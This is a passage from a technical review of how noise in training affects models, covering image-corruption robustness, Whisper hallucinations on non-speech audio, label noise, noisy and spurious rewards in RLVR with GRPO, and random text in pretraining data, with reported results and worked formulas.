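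The approximation drops all higher powers of σ, so it can fail when f bends sharply within the range of the noise. It also assumes squared error, while most image classifiers train with a different error function. The penalty treats all directions alike, so it encourages stability against small changes in any direction but gives little reason to expect stability against a large, coordinated change such as fog.

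### Networks that handled only their own noise

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one kind of distortion. The task was to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each copy did better on the distortion it had trained on than human observers, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

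However, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. The reverse was also true. The two kinds of noise look similar to people, although the researchers measured human accuracy only on uniform noise and relied on informal comparisons for salt-and-pepper noise.

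Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Two more networks were each trained on eight distortions, with one of the two kinds of noise left out. They did well on all eight but got only 11% to 14% right on the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6%, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Noise can also cause a network that has never trained on it to make a consistent error. Geirhos and colleagues found that ResNet-152, trained on ordinary photographs, classified almost every picture containing strong uniform noise as a bottle, even though the noise was different in each picture.

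### When the benefit carries over to other corruptions

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got much better results from noise in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They took a ResNet-50 already trained to classify clean photographs and trained it further, adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each batch. Of the noise strengths they tried, σ = 0.5 worked best, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

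Average accuracy on ImageNet-C, the set of 15 corruptions described earlier, rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Some of this gain is unsurprising because the test includes Gaussian noise. Without the three noise corruptions, accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

The table gives accuracy for some of the corruptions. Speckle noise is stronger in brighter areas and is not among the 15 test corruptions. The last column is for a network trained with Gaussian noise at the five strengths used in the test.

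| Test corruption | No noise in training | Speckle noise | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian, the test's five strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29% | 55% | 58% | 67% |
| Impulse (salt-and-pepper) noise | 24% | 49% | 57% | 64% |
| Glass blur | 27% | 32% | 38% | 33% |
| Pixelation | 45% | 49% | 55% | 50% |
| Snow | 33% | 34% | 35% | 34% |
| Contrast | 39% | 41% | 39% | 41% |
| Fog | 46% | 46% | 44% | 45% |

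Training on speckle noise doubled accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise, so training on one kind of noise can help a network handle another. Geirhos and colleagues found almost no such benefit, but Rusak and colleagues point out that this earlier study used far stronger noise. Its salt-and-pepper training images came in eight strengths, four of which replaced at least 50% of the pixels, and the strongest replaced 95%.

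At such strengths, a network may learn a method that works for only one kind of noise. Salt-and-pepper noise, for example, leaves some pixels unchanged, so a network can recover much of the picture by ignoring pure black and white pixels. This would not work on uniform noise, which alters every pixel. That would explain the failure, though neither study tested it.

The training procedure probably matters too. Noise with σ = 0.5 is strong, turning about a third of mid-grey values fully black or white, but Rusak and colleagues kept half of the images clean and started from a trained network. Their results were worse when they trained from scratch with Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues, who also trained from scratch and added noise to every image, had found only a small benefit. No experiment varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

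#### Why fog doesn't improve

In an image, broad variations in brightness are called low spatial frequencies, and fine detail such as edges and texture is called high spatial frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) found that training on Gaussian noise made networks less sensitive to changes at high frequencies but more sensitive to changes at low ones. Much of the energy in noise is at high frequencies, while fog and loss of contrast mainly affect low ones, so the finding fits the results above. It may also explain the gains on blur, since blur removes fine detail that the network has learned to rely on less.

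Making a network extremely robust to noise brings limited benefits against other corruptions. Rusak and colleagues trained a classifier against a second network that searched for the most harmful noise that was independent from pixel to pixel. The typical length of the Gaussian noise vector needed to cause an error rose from 74.8 with ordinary noise training to 136.7 with this method. Accuracy on corruptions other than noise rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%.

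#### One strength of noise or several?

*Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) varies the strength of the noise during training because a network may memorise a fixed strength and then do poorly on other noise. Rusak and colleagues, however, concluded that a single strength is enough, and that mixing several can reduce robustness to corruptions other than noise.

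The two positions conflict less than they appear to. In the table, training on a mixture of noise strengths gave better results on noise, while training on a single strength gave better results on blur and pixelation. But the mixture used the same strengths as the test and went no higher than σ = 0.38, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of varying the strength.

### How many noisy images does it take?

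Training on noisy inputs can make a system more robust, and surprisingly few noisy examples are needed if the noise in use matches the noise in training. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the training images in nine steps, using Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or blur at three strengths each, and ran every experiment ten times.

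A network trained only on clean images classified about 25% of test images correctly when salt-and-pepper noise affected 20% of the pixels. Corrupting 10% to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at 91% to 92%. For the strongest blur, corrupting the same share of training images raised accuracy from about 20% to above 80%. Training on blurred images reduced accuracy on clean images more than training on noisy ones did. The paper reports a drop of around 20% for the two stronger blur settings as the share of blurred training images increased.

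Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues suggest that limited noise in training makes models more resilient in real-world conditions. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, because they tested each network only on clean images and on the corruption it was trained on, at the same strength. Each network may have learned to handle only that corruption, like the networks that failed on unfamiliar noise in 2018.

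### Noise that imitates other damage

Noise can protect against blur or rotation if it varies in the same directions as the damage. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* by adding noise to a network's activations (the values its layers compute) instead of to the image. They used a small six-layer network and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of tiny greyscale pictures of clothing.

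They first ran the trained network on clean and corrupted versions of the training images and recorded how the corruption changed the second layer's activations. From these changes they computed a covariance matrix C, which describes how much the change in each activation varies and which changes vary together. They then added Gaussian noise with covariance C to that layer's activations, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers on clean images.

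The smoothness formula suggests why this should help. For noise with covariance C, the penalty σ²‖∇f‖² becomes

∇fᵀ C ∇f

Training with noise penalises sharp changes in a system's output, mainly along the directions in which the noise varies. If blur shifts certain activations together, noise that shifts them together trains the later layers to ignore that shift. Independent noise of the same average strength spreads its effect over all directions, including many along which blur has little effect.

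The table shows accuracy on corrupted images, averaged over ten runs. The average variance of the noise was the same in both noisy conditions.

| Corruption | Structured noise | Independent noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 30% | 28% |
| Black square over part of the picture | 78% | 44% | 46% |
| Contrast | 49% | 16% | 23% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 62% | 59% |
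| Elastic stretching | 77% | 79% | 79% |

Structured noise helped a great deal against every corruption tested here except elastic stretching, but mostly only when its covariance came from that same corruption. Noise derived from motion blur, for example, did little against rotation. The main exception was Gaussian and impulse noise, which protected well against each other, in agreement with the results on photographs.

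The method also needs corrupted images in advance, even though the retraining uses clean ones. Preble and colleagues did not compare it with training on blurred or rotated images, which would use the same information more directly. When they made a similar comparison for attacks, training directly on attacked images worked better, with 74% accuracy compared with 57% for their method. Stronger noise in the activations also reduced accuracy on clean images.

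### Quieter over noise, worse on speech

In speech recognition, developers add recordings without speech to the training data and pair them with empty transcripts, so that the recogniser learns to write nothing when there is no speech. A recogniser that never wrote anything would pass any test on noise alone, so Zolkepli also measured how well recognisers transcribe real speech. He tested three versions of Whisper and two versions that other developers had trained further on Malay speech and non-speech audio.

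One test used 1,168 clips of sounds without voices. Another used 6,267 clips of synthetic voices speaking 83 languages and saying phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". In these clips, the phrase is the correct transcript.

The fine-tuned version that produced words on the fewest non-speech clips did so on 9.3% of them, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But it correctly transcribed only 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also returned an empty transcript for 58.0% of the clips in which a speaker repeats a word or sound.

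This version is a fine-tuned form of turbo, a variant with 4 decoder layers instead of 32, so comparing it with large-v3 is misleading. The next table puts each fine-tuned version below the model it came from. The last column gives the character error rate averaged over 58 languages. Like WER, this rate can exceed 100%.

| Recogniser | Words on non-speech clips | Spoken phrases recovered | Wrong characters, 58 languages |
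|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper turbo | 80.7% | 68.0% | 51% |
| Malay version of turbo | 9.3% | 41.1% | 168% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 98.8% | 63.6% | 42% |
| Malay version of large-v2 | 76.0% | 31.3% | 178% |

The quiet version still lost 27 points on the spoken phrases compared with its own starting point. Zolkepli concludes that it learned to write less in general instead of learning to detect silence. But the other Malay version lost 32 points even though it still wrote words over most of the noise, which casts doubt on this conclusion. The phrases cover 83 languages, and both versions had become far worse at languages in general, so specialising in Malay could explain much of the loss.

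The kind of error supports the same conclusion. An empty transcript gets 100% of the characters wrong, but for at least half of the phrases the quiet version got 38.5% or less wrong, so it usually wrote something close to the phrase. The empty transcripts for repeated speech are better evidence that it stays silent too often. To measure the effect of the non-speech audio itself, the developers would need to train turbo on the same Malay speech with and without that audio.

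### Do spoken examples of the same phrases help?

Zolkepli argues that a recogniser needs training on both noise with an empty transcript and speech in which somebody really says "thank you for watching". Few such recordings exist, so he generated 22,845 training clips with synthetic voices. He then fine-tuned large-v3 twice in each of 33 configurations, once with these clips and once without, and kept the other settings the same within each pair.

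In 31 of the 33 pairs, adding the spoken phrases reduced the share of real voice-free clips whose transcripts contained invented words, by a median of 11.8 percentage points. It raised the share of phrases recovered in 32 pairs, by a median of 18.6 percentage points. None of the 33 runs without the phrases recovered more than 60.2%, while the original model recovered 69.8%. In this more controlled comparison, training on noise without the phrases therefore seemed to damage recognition.

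The table shows two of the pairs. The first contains the run that Zolkepli calls the best. The second contains the run that produced the least text when given noise, among those that were trained with the phrases and met his limit for acceptable accuracy, an English word error rate of at most 4.0%.

| Training | Voice-free clips with words | Phrases recovered | English WER | Wrong characters, 58 languages |
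|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 99.9% | 69.8% | 3.5% | 30.5% |
| Best run's settings, no phrases | 15.0% | 51.1% | 4.1% | 68.0% |
| Same settings, with phrases | 47.8% | 82.7% | 4.1% | 39.8% |
| Second pair, no phrases | 97.9% | 58.5% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| Same settings, with phrases | 61.1% | 81.0% | 3.5% | 38.5% |

In the best run's pair, the phrases made the recogniser produce text from noise more often. That run also narrowly misses the accuracy limit. The original model's 99.9% is high partly because the test consists of recordings chosen for having made a model fail. This selection does not affect the comparison within each pair.

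Adding the phrases also changed the balance of the training data, reducing the share of clips with an empty transcript from 77% to 47%. Every run used 16,000 clips, so the runs with phrases had roughly 7,500 empty transcripts and the others about 12,300. Surprisingly, the runs with fewer examples of silence usually produced less invented text. Zolkepli regards the change in balance as part of how the remedy works, but it also makes it unclear whether these particular phrases matter. Adding the same number of other short spoken clips would have tested that.

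The gain in recovered phrases may also be partly specific to synthetic speech, since the training and test clips came from the same collection. None of the 66 runs reproduced the quiet Malay version's most obvious fault. They produced empty transcripts for at most 0.6% of the repeated-speech clips, possibly because all had been trained on 2,514 such clips with correct transcripts.

The best fine-tuning run still produced words on nearly half of the voice-free clips, and every fine-tuned version was worse than the original across the 58 languages. Runs that adjusted only the attention layers produced words on at least 76% of the clips, although Calm-Whisper had greatly reduced such errors on city sounds by retraining a few attention heads. The study is a single-author preprint that used one random seed for all runs, so others still need to repeat it.

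### Does filtering a teacher's inventions hide the fault?

Developers who train a new speech recogniser (the student) on the transcripts of an existing one such as Whisper (the teacher) usually filter out transcripts that look invented. Zolkepli argues that this cleans the data but does not teach the student what to do when nobody speaks. The filter removes the clips in which the teacher transcribed noise as words. It would be more useful to keep those clips and replace their transcripts with empty ones.

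His search for failures gives some support to part of this argument. Large-v3 looped or wrote words when there was no speech on 54.70% of the clips he checked from AudioSet, which contains unedited background noise. The rate was only 0.41% on GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and videos already cut into segments of speech. A student trained on segments like these would rarely encounter audio without speech.

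But he did not train or measure any students, so the claim that they inherit the fault is untested. A student that starts with the teacher's parameters might keep the fault, while one trained from scratch would have to acquire it another way. A direct test would be to train identical students on unfiltered transcripts, on filtered ones, and on filtered ones plus noise with empty transcripts, then compare them on noise and real speech. Existing students are not enough to test the claim. Canary-1B-v2, for example, learned from filtered Whisper transcripts, but its developers also added non-speech audio to its training data.

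## What do wrong labels and noisy rewards teach a model?

As in the earlier example of the mislabelled huskies, random label errors tend to average out, but a model can learn errors that follow a pattern. This difference also helps explain a recent dispute about language models that improved at mathematics even though their rewards were wrong or random.

### Why random errors can cancel out

Suppose a training set has K classes, each label is wrong with probability δ, and errors are spread evenly over the other classes. An example has its correct label with probability 1 − δ and any particular wrong label with probability δ/(K − 1). With ten classes and δ = 80%, about 20% of the examples in a class have the correct label, and about 8.9% have each wrong label. The correct label remains the most common one until the error rate reaches (K − 1)/K, which is 90% for ten classes.

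A model that learned these proportions exactly would give the right class a probability of only 20%, but would still choose that class. It needs plenty of data to do so, because among ten similar images we expect two right labels and about one for each wrong class, so a wrong class will often tie or lead by chance. Among 1,000 similar images, the right class leads each rival by about 111 labels, and chance typically changes that lead by about 17.

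A network can also memorise wrong labels. *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) showed that networks can fit a training set with entirely random labels, which teaches them nothing useful about new examples. But *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) found that networks can learn despite heavy random label noise if they have enough data. The two findings are compatible because networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples sooner than mislabelled ones.

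Test sets contain label errors too, as Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found for widely used benchmarks in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. A wrong test label penalises a correct answer, and it can reward a model that learned the same mistake in training.

### When the errors follow a pattern

Real labelling errors are rarely spread evenly across examples. People mislabel blurred pictures more often than sharp ones, and are more likely to confuse a dog with a cat than with a truck. Researchers call this instance-dependent noise, because the chance of an error depends on the individual example. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) produces this noise by damaging images in known ways. For example, impulse noise can fill the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like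 an 8. Four classifiers then label each damaged image, and one of their answers, picked at random, becomes the training label. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, 15 corruptions at three severities gave 45 sets of labels, with error rates from 8.3% to 75.0%.

The errors are often concentrated in one class. With Gaussian noise of medium severity, 49.2% of the labels were wrong, and the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points. Only 24.1% of the images with that label were frogs. If the same number of errors had been spread evenly across all classes, about 51% of the "frog" labels would have been right.

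Islam and colleagues then trained networks on the original, undamaged images with these labels. They compared ordinary training with two methods designed for noisy labels, which both assume that mislabelled examples are harder to fit. Co-Teaching trains two networks together, and each selects the examples on which its own error is smallest for the other to train on. DivideMix separates the examples by error size and treats those with large errors as unlabelled. The table shows accuracy on clean test images. In the comparison rows, the wrong labels came from imperfect classifiers that had seen undamaged images.

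| Source of the labels | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect classifiers | 10.8% | 84.4% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0% | 86.8% | 71.9% |
| Imperfect classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1% | 42.8% | 45.2% |
| Severe pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5% | 27.1% | 37.0% |

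When about half the labels were wrong, the pattern of the errors had little effect on ordinary training but a large effect on the two remedies. Co-Teaching helped slightly with labels from imperfect classifiers but did serious harm with labels from corrupted images. The harm persisted even when the data included only images that all four classifiers had labelled correctly before the images were corrupted.

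The proposed explanation is that a wrong label can match what the damaged image looks like, so the network fits it easily and the remedy treats it as correct. That makes sense for networks trained on the damaged images, and Co-Teaching did even worse on images with severe loss of contrast (22.1%). It does not explain the results in the table, because those networks were trained on clean images, which don't resemble their wrong labels. The concentration of labels in one class may be the main cause there. When almost a third of the examples are labelled "frog", a network learns to give that label a higher probability, so even a wrong "frog" produces a fairly small error.

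The study did not train models on evenly flipped labels, so it does not measure how much worse patterned errors are than random ones. DivideMix did worse than ordinary training when only a tenth of the labels were wrong, which suggests that its settings did not suit the task. The label sets most similar to human disagreement all came from mild corruptions, and Co-Teaching worked well at mild severity, so the failures may be less common with human labellers than they are in the table.

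### From labels to rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes several answers to the same problem, and an automatic checker compares each one with a reference answer. The most common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), gives each answer a reward R of 1 or 0 and converts it to an advantage:

advantage = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

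Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the checker accepts 4 of 16 answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. If it accepts all or none of them, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

A wrong reference answer does direct harm only if the model sometimes gives that answer, because training then rewards the mistake. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call these labels active and other wrong labels inactive. When a label is inactive, the checker rejects every answer the model gives, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

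Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on 800 mathematics problems. Before training, it averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training still raised the average to 36.2% when 90% of the labels were wrong but inactive, but lowered it to 21.7% when 90% were wrong and active.

### Can a model learn from wrong rewards?

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that some families of models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or favoured incorrect answers. When a model was trained on reference answers that were supposedly all wrong, its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by up to 24%. The final score was within 5% of what the same model achieved when trained on correct answers.

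Shao and colleagues suggest that the models learned useful ways of reasoning in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning brought these out even when the rewards were wrong. This would explain why the effect depended on the model family, since reinforcement learning could not bring out habits a model lacked. They also present evidence that clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can change a probability, reduces the harm from wrong rewards. Other researchers concluded more broadly that a better algorithm could largely make up for poor data.

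#### Correct answers in the "incorrect" data

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked a random sample of 20 supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the reference listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the right answer in a different format.

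They then cleaned the whole dataset. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, a program compared these with the "wrong" answer, and GPT-5 judged the cases the program had not matched. The researchers corrected GPT-5's instructions until it made no errors in a fresh sample of 100. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 9.0% lower accuracy on MATH-500 when trained on the cleaned set than when trained on correct answers. Its accuracy was also 10.0% lower on problems from the AIME mathematics competition and 8.5% lower on the easier AMC. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its final answer in a box, right or wrong. Smaller amounts of noise did less harm, with a loss of 1.5% when 10% of the answers were wrong.

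These wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, so many of them were active. During training the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong answers than on the correct ones, presumably because it could earn that reward by repeating those mistakes. Its solutions to AIME problems averaged 932 tokens, compared with 1,343 with clean data.

Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as reference answers, and the model ended up 6.7% to 27.8% below its level before training. This is surprising because a model should rarely give the random number, so the labels should mostly have no effect. GRPO's reward scaling may partly explain the drop. If one answer in 16 matches by luck, its advantage is +3.87, more than twice what each matching answer gets when four match.

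#### What the new results refute

The cleaned data refutes the claim that this model learns almost as well from entirely wrong answers as from correct ones, because the earlier "wrong" answers included some correct ones. Zhu and Kang's tests also undermine the broader claim that algorithms can make up for poor data. They trained with five improved algorithms on data with half the answers wrong. None gained more than 2% over ordinary GRPO on all benchmarks, and all scored 3.1% to 7.3% below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data.

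Other findings from the original work still hold. Training on wrong answers slightly improved the model's results with one attempt per problem, but with several attempts the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box gave a similar result, which supports the idea that reinforcement learning can bring out existing abilities without teaching new mathematics. Zhu and Kang did not test rewards that ignore the answer, such as coin flips, and their mathematics experiments used only one model.

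Zhu and Kang also did not repeat an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), who randomly flipped up to 40% of the rewards and still reported a large improvement. They object that real checkers usually follow fixed rules and do not make random errors. Their objection is a reason to doubt how well the result applies in practice, but it does not show that the result is wrong.

#### Errors by human annotators

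Their second experiment used real mistakes, in a task where the model turns a question into a database query. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used collection, and found errors in 372 (62%). One researcher corrected each example and another checked the correction. The team then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected examples. The models trained on the originals scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower.

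The test set also needed correction, because 161 of the 498 examples in the original version had errors. A score on the uncorrected version would have partly measured agreement with those errors.

These losses are perhaps smaller than expected, given that most training examples contain errors. Many of the wrong queries were probably inactive or returned the right result for some other reason, but the study does not report how many.

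### When does a noisy checker still teach the right thing?

A checker can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that the direction of learning depends on a single number that combines both kinds of error:

J = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

These shares are the true-positive rate (TPR) and the false-positive rate (FPR). A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0.

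The reason follows from how GRPO computes the advantage. Let p be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer. The average reward is then

q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p

and the standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(q(1 − q)). A right answer has an average advantage of (TPR − q)/σ and a wrong one (FPR − q)/σ. The difference between them is J/σ, so right answers gain on wrong ones whenever J is positive.

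Suppose that a model solves a problem 20% of the time, so p = 0.8. The table compares two checkers.

| | J above zero | J below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 50% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 60% |
| J | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Average reward q | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Average advantage of a right answer | +1.18 | −0.16 |
| Average advantage of a wrong answer | −0.30 | +0.04 |

With the better checker, 47% of the accepted answers are wrong, because the model produces so many more wrong answers than right ones. Training still improves the model, since a right answer is more likely to be rewarded than a wrong one. With the other checker, a wrong answer is slightly more likely to be rewarded, so training makes wrong answers more common.

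In a simplified model with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, the probability of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. The rate is zero when p is 0 or 1, so training cannot teach the model to solve a problem that it never gets right by chance. Otherwise p falls towards 0 if J is positive, stays the same if J is zero and rises towards 1 if J is negative.

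#### Experiments around zero

Rad and colleagues tested this on Python programming with Qwen2.5-3B, using 10,239 training problems and 594 test problems. They ran each answer through a set of tests, then randomly changed the verdict at chosen rates. They trained the model five times at each setting, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

| J | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Problems solved after training |
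|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The direction matches the prediction in every row. At J = 0 the reward is random, and the gain was only 0.6 points. This differs from the improvement *Spurious Rewards* reported with random rewards, but that study tested mathematics and found that the effect depended on the model family.

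The model collapsed faster than the equation predicts. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, learning at J = −0.1 should start about 15 times more slowly than with a perfect checker. Yet the model lost 12.6 points in the time it took a model trained with a perfect checker to gain 8.0. One possible cause is that the training software gave no reward to answers over the length limit. If a failing model writes longer answers, some correct ones may also go unrewarded, which would lower J further.

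At J = 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones, which the equation can also explain. For a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, J/σ is 1.56 if the checker rejects 70% of right answers and 0.68 if it accepts 70% of wrong ones. The model should therefore learn more than twice as fast at first when the checker rejects right answers as when it accepts wrong ones.

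Rad and colleagues also predict that noise changes the rate of learning but not its final result, as long as J is positive. At J = 0.5, for example, training should take roughly twice as long to reach the same accuracy. The experiments do not establish this, because they stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

#### Why wrong reference answers do more harm

The J threshold may explain why random reward errors and wrong reference answers have such different effects. When Lv and colleagues flipped 40% of the rewards, the checker accepted 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. J, the difference between these rates, was therefore 0.2, so the model should improve. Each flip was also independent, so the errors for any one problem tended to cancel out over many attempts.

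When a problem's reference answer is wrong, the checker makes the same error every time the model attempts the problem. Suppose that 10% of the references are wrong, and that on those problems 30% of the model's wrong answers match the reference. Across the whole training set, the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones, so J = 0.90 − 0.03 = 0.87. On each affected problem, however, it accepts no right answers and 30% of wrong ones, so J = 0 − 0.30 = −0.30. A high J across the training set can therefore hide problems on which the checker rewards only wrong answers.

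Learning from other problems can partly compensate for a wrong label, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them. Yang and colleagues found that when half the labels were wrong, the model's most common answer at first became more accurate on both mislabelled and correctly labelled problems. Later in training, accuracy on the mislabelled problems fell behind.

### Correcting the rewards

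If we know how often a checker makes each kind of error, we can adjust the rewards to cancel the errors on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two such corrections. The backward correction replaces the observed reward R with

corrected reward = (R − FPR) / J

Suppose the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, so J is 0.7. An accepted answer then receives a reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one receives −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. A right answer averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, as with a perfect checker. GRPO usually scales rewards by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, which would undo this correction, so the method skips that scaling. When J is close to zero, dividing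 by it greatly magnifies random variation.

The forward correction avoids the division and needs only the share of right answers that the checker rejects. If that share is 20%, an accepted answer gets a weight of +0.2 and a rejected answer gets −0.8. The weights average zero for right answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training pushes the model away from wrong answers without pushing it away from right ones.

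Cai and colleagues estimated that share during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers, a step they call an appeal. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
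| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The correction improved on the plain checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. For three of the four models, accepting the successful appeals without a correction was worse than ignoring them, perhaps because the small language model also accepted wrong answers. Using the small language model as the only judge was worse still, and left the Llama model below its starting score.

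In another test, the checker rejected 5% of right answers in standard formats and 45% of those in other formats, such as decimals. It also accepted 20% of all wrong answers. Without a correction, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. The backward correction raised it to 31.2% and the forward one to 31.9%.

The fall without a correction is puzzling because the model should have improved with J at 0.75 for standard formats and 0.35 for the others. The corrected scores are also about the same as the 31.6% that this model reached with an ordinary checker and no correction. Much of the gain of about 14 points therefore comes from the uncorrected run's poor result.

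The forward correction was one of the five algorithms that failed to make up for wrong reference answers in Zhu and Kang's tests, even though the researchers gave it the true error rate. On the uncorrected database examples, models trained with it scored 5.1% to 16.3% below those trained on corrected examples. This fits the argument about J, since a correction based on the average error rate does not identify which references are wrong.

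### Replacing suspect reference answers

Yang and colleagues try to identify the wrong reference answers during training. Their method, Online Label Refinement, records the model's most common answer to each problem at every pass through the data. After a few passes, it replaces the reference answer with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of the model's attempts has been rising and it was also the most common answer in most earlier passes.

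The next table shows the average on the same six benchmarks for Qwen3-4B-Base, without and with the method.

| Wrong labels | Inactive labels, without → with | Active labels, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% → 44.9% | 38.2% → 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% → 44.4% | 37.0% → 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% → 44.9% | 35.5% → 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% → 38.9% | 35.0% → 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% → 37.4% | 21.7% → 25.1% |

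The gains averaged 3.6 points for inactive labels and 3.9 for active ones, but they varied irregularly with the error rate, so the individual figures are probably uncertain. With 4,000 training problems and half the labels wrong, the gains were 5.6 points for inactive labels and 3.6 for active ones. In the run with 50% active labels, more than 90% of the replacement answers were correct.

Selecting examples with small errors, the idea behind Co-Teaching, again failed badly, reducing the average from 35.5% to 18.1% when half the labels were wrong and active. In RLVR, a small error often means that the checker accepted all of the model's answers or none of them, which is little evidence of whether the reference answer is right.

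The replacement method works only if the model's most common answer tends to be right. The mathematical argument for the method assumes that the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong reference. If a model keeps making the same mistake, that mistake can meet both conditions and replace a correct reference.

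## What does random text in the training corpus do to a language model?

Random text usually does little harm to a language model beyond taking the place of useful text. But noise made of a few tokens scattered through real documents can make training fail completely, at least in tests with a high learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters).

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, give three reasons why web data contains random text: decoding errors that turn a page into meaningless symbols, defences against automated copying, and websites that nobody maintains. Hash codes such as "4f2a9c1e0d", which programmers use to label files and changes, look random even on a page that works properly. Developers filter their data, but cleaning everything would take too much computing, so some noise remains.

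### Noise kept apart from the text

Ru and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. They added random tokens amounting to 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. They drew these roughly evenly from the vocabulary of about 50,000, except that about 100 appeared more often, as some do in real garbled pages. The noise formed a separate block after the real text, so it did not interrupt any documents.

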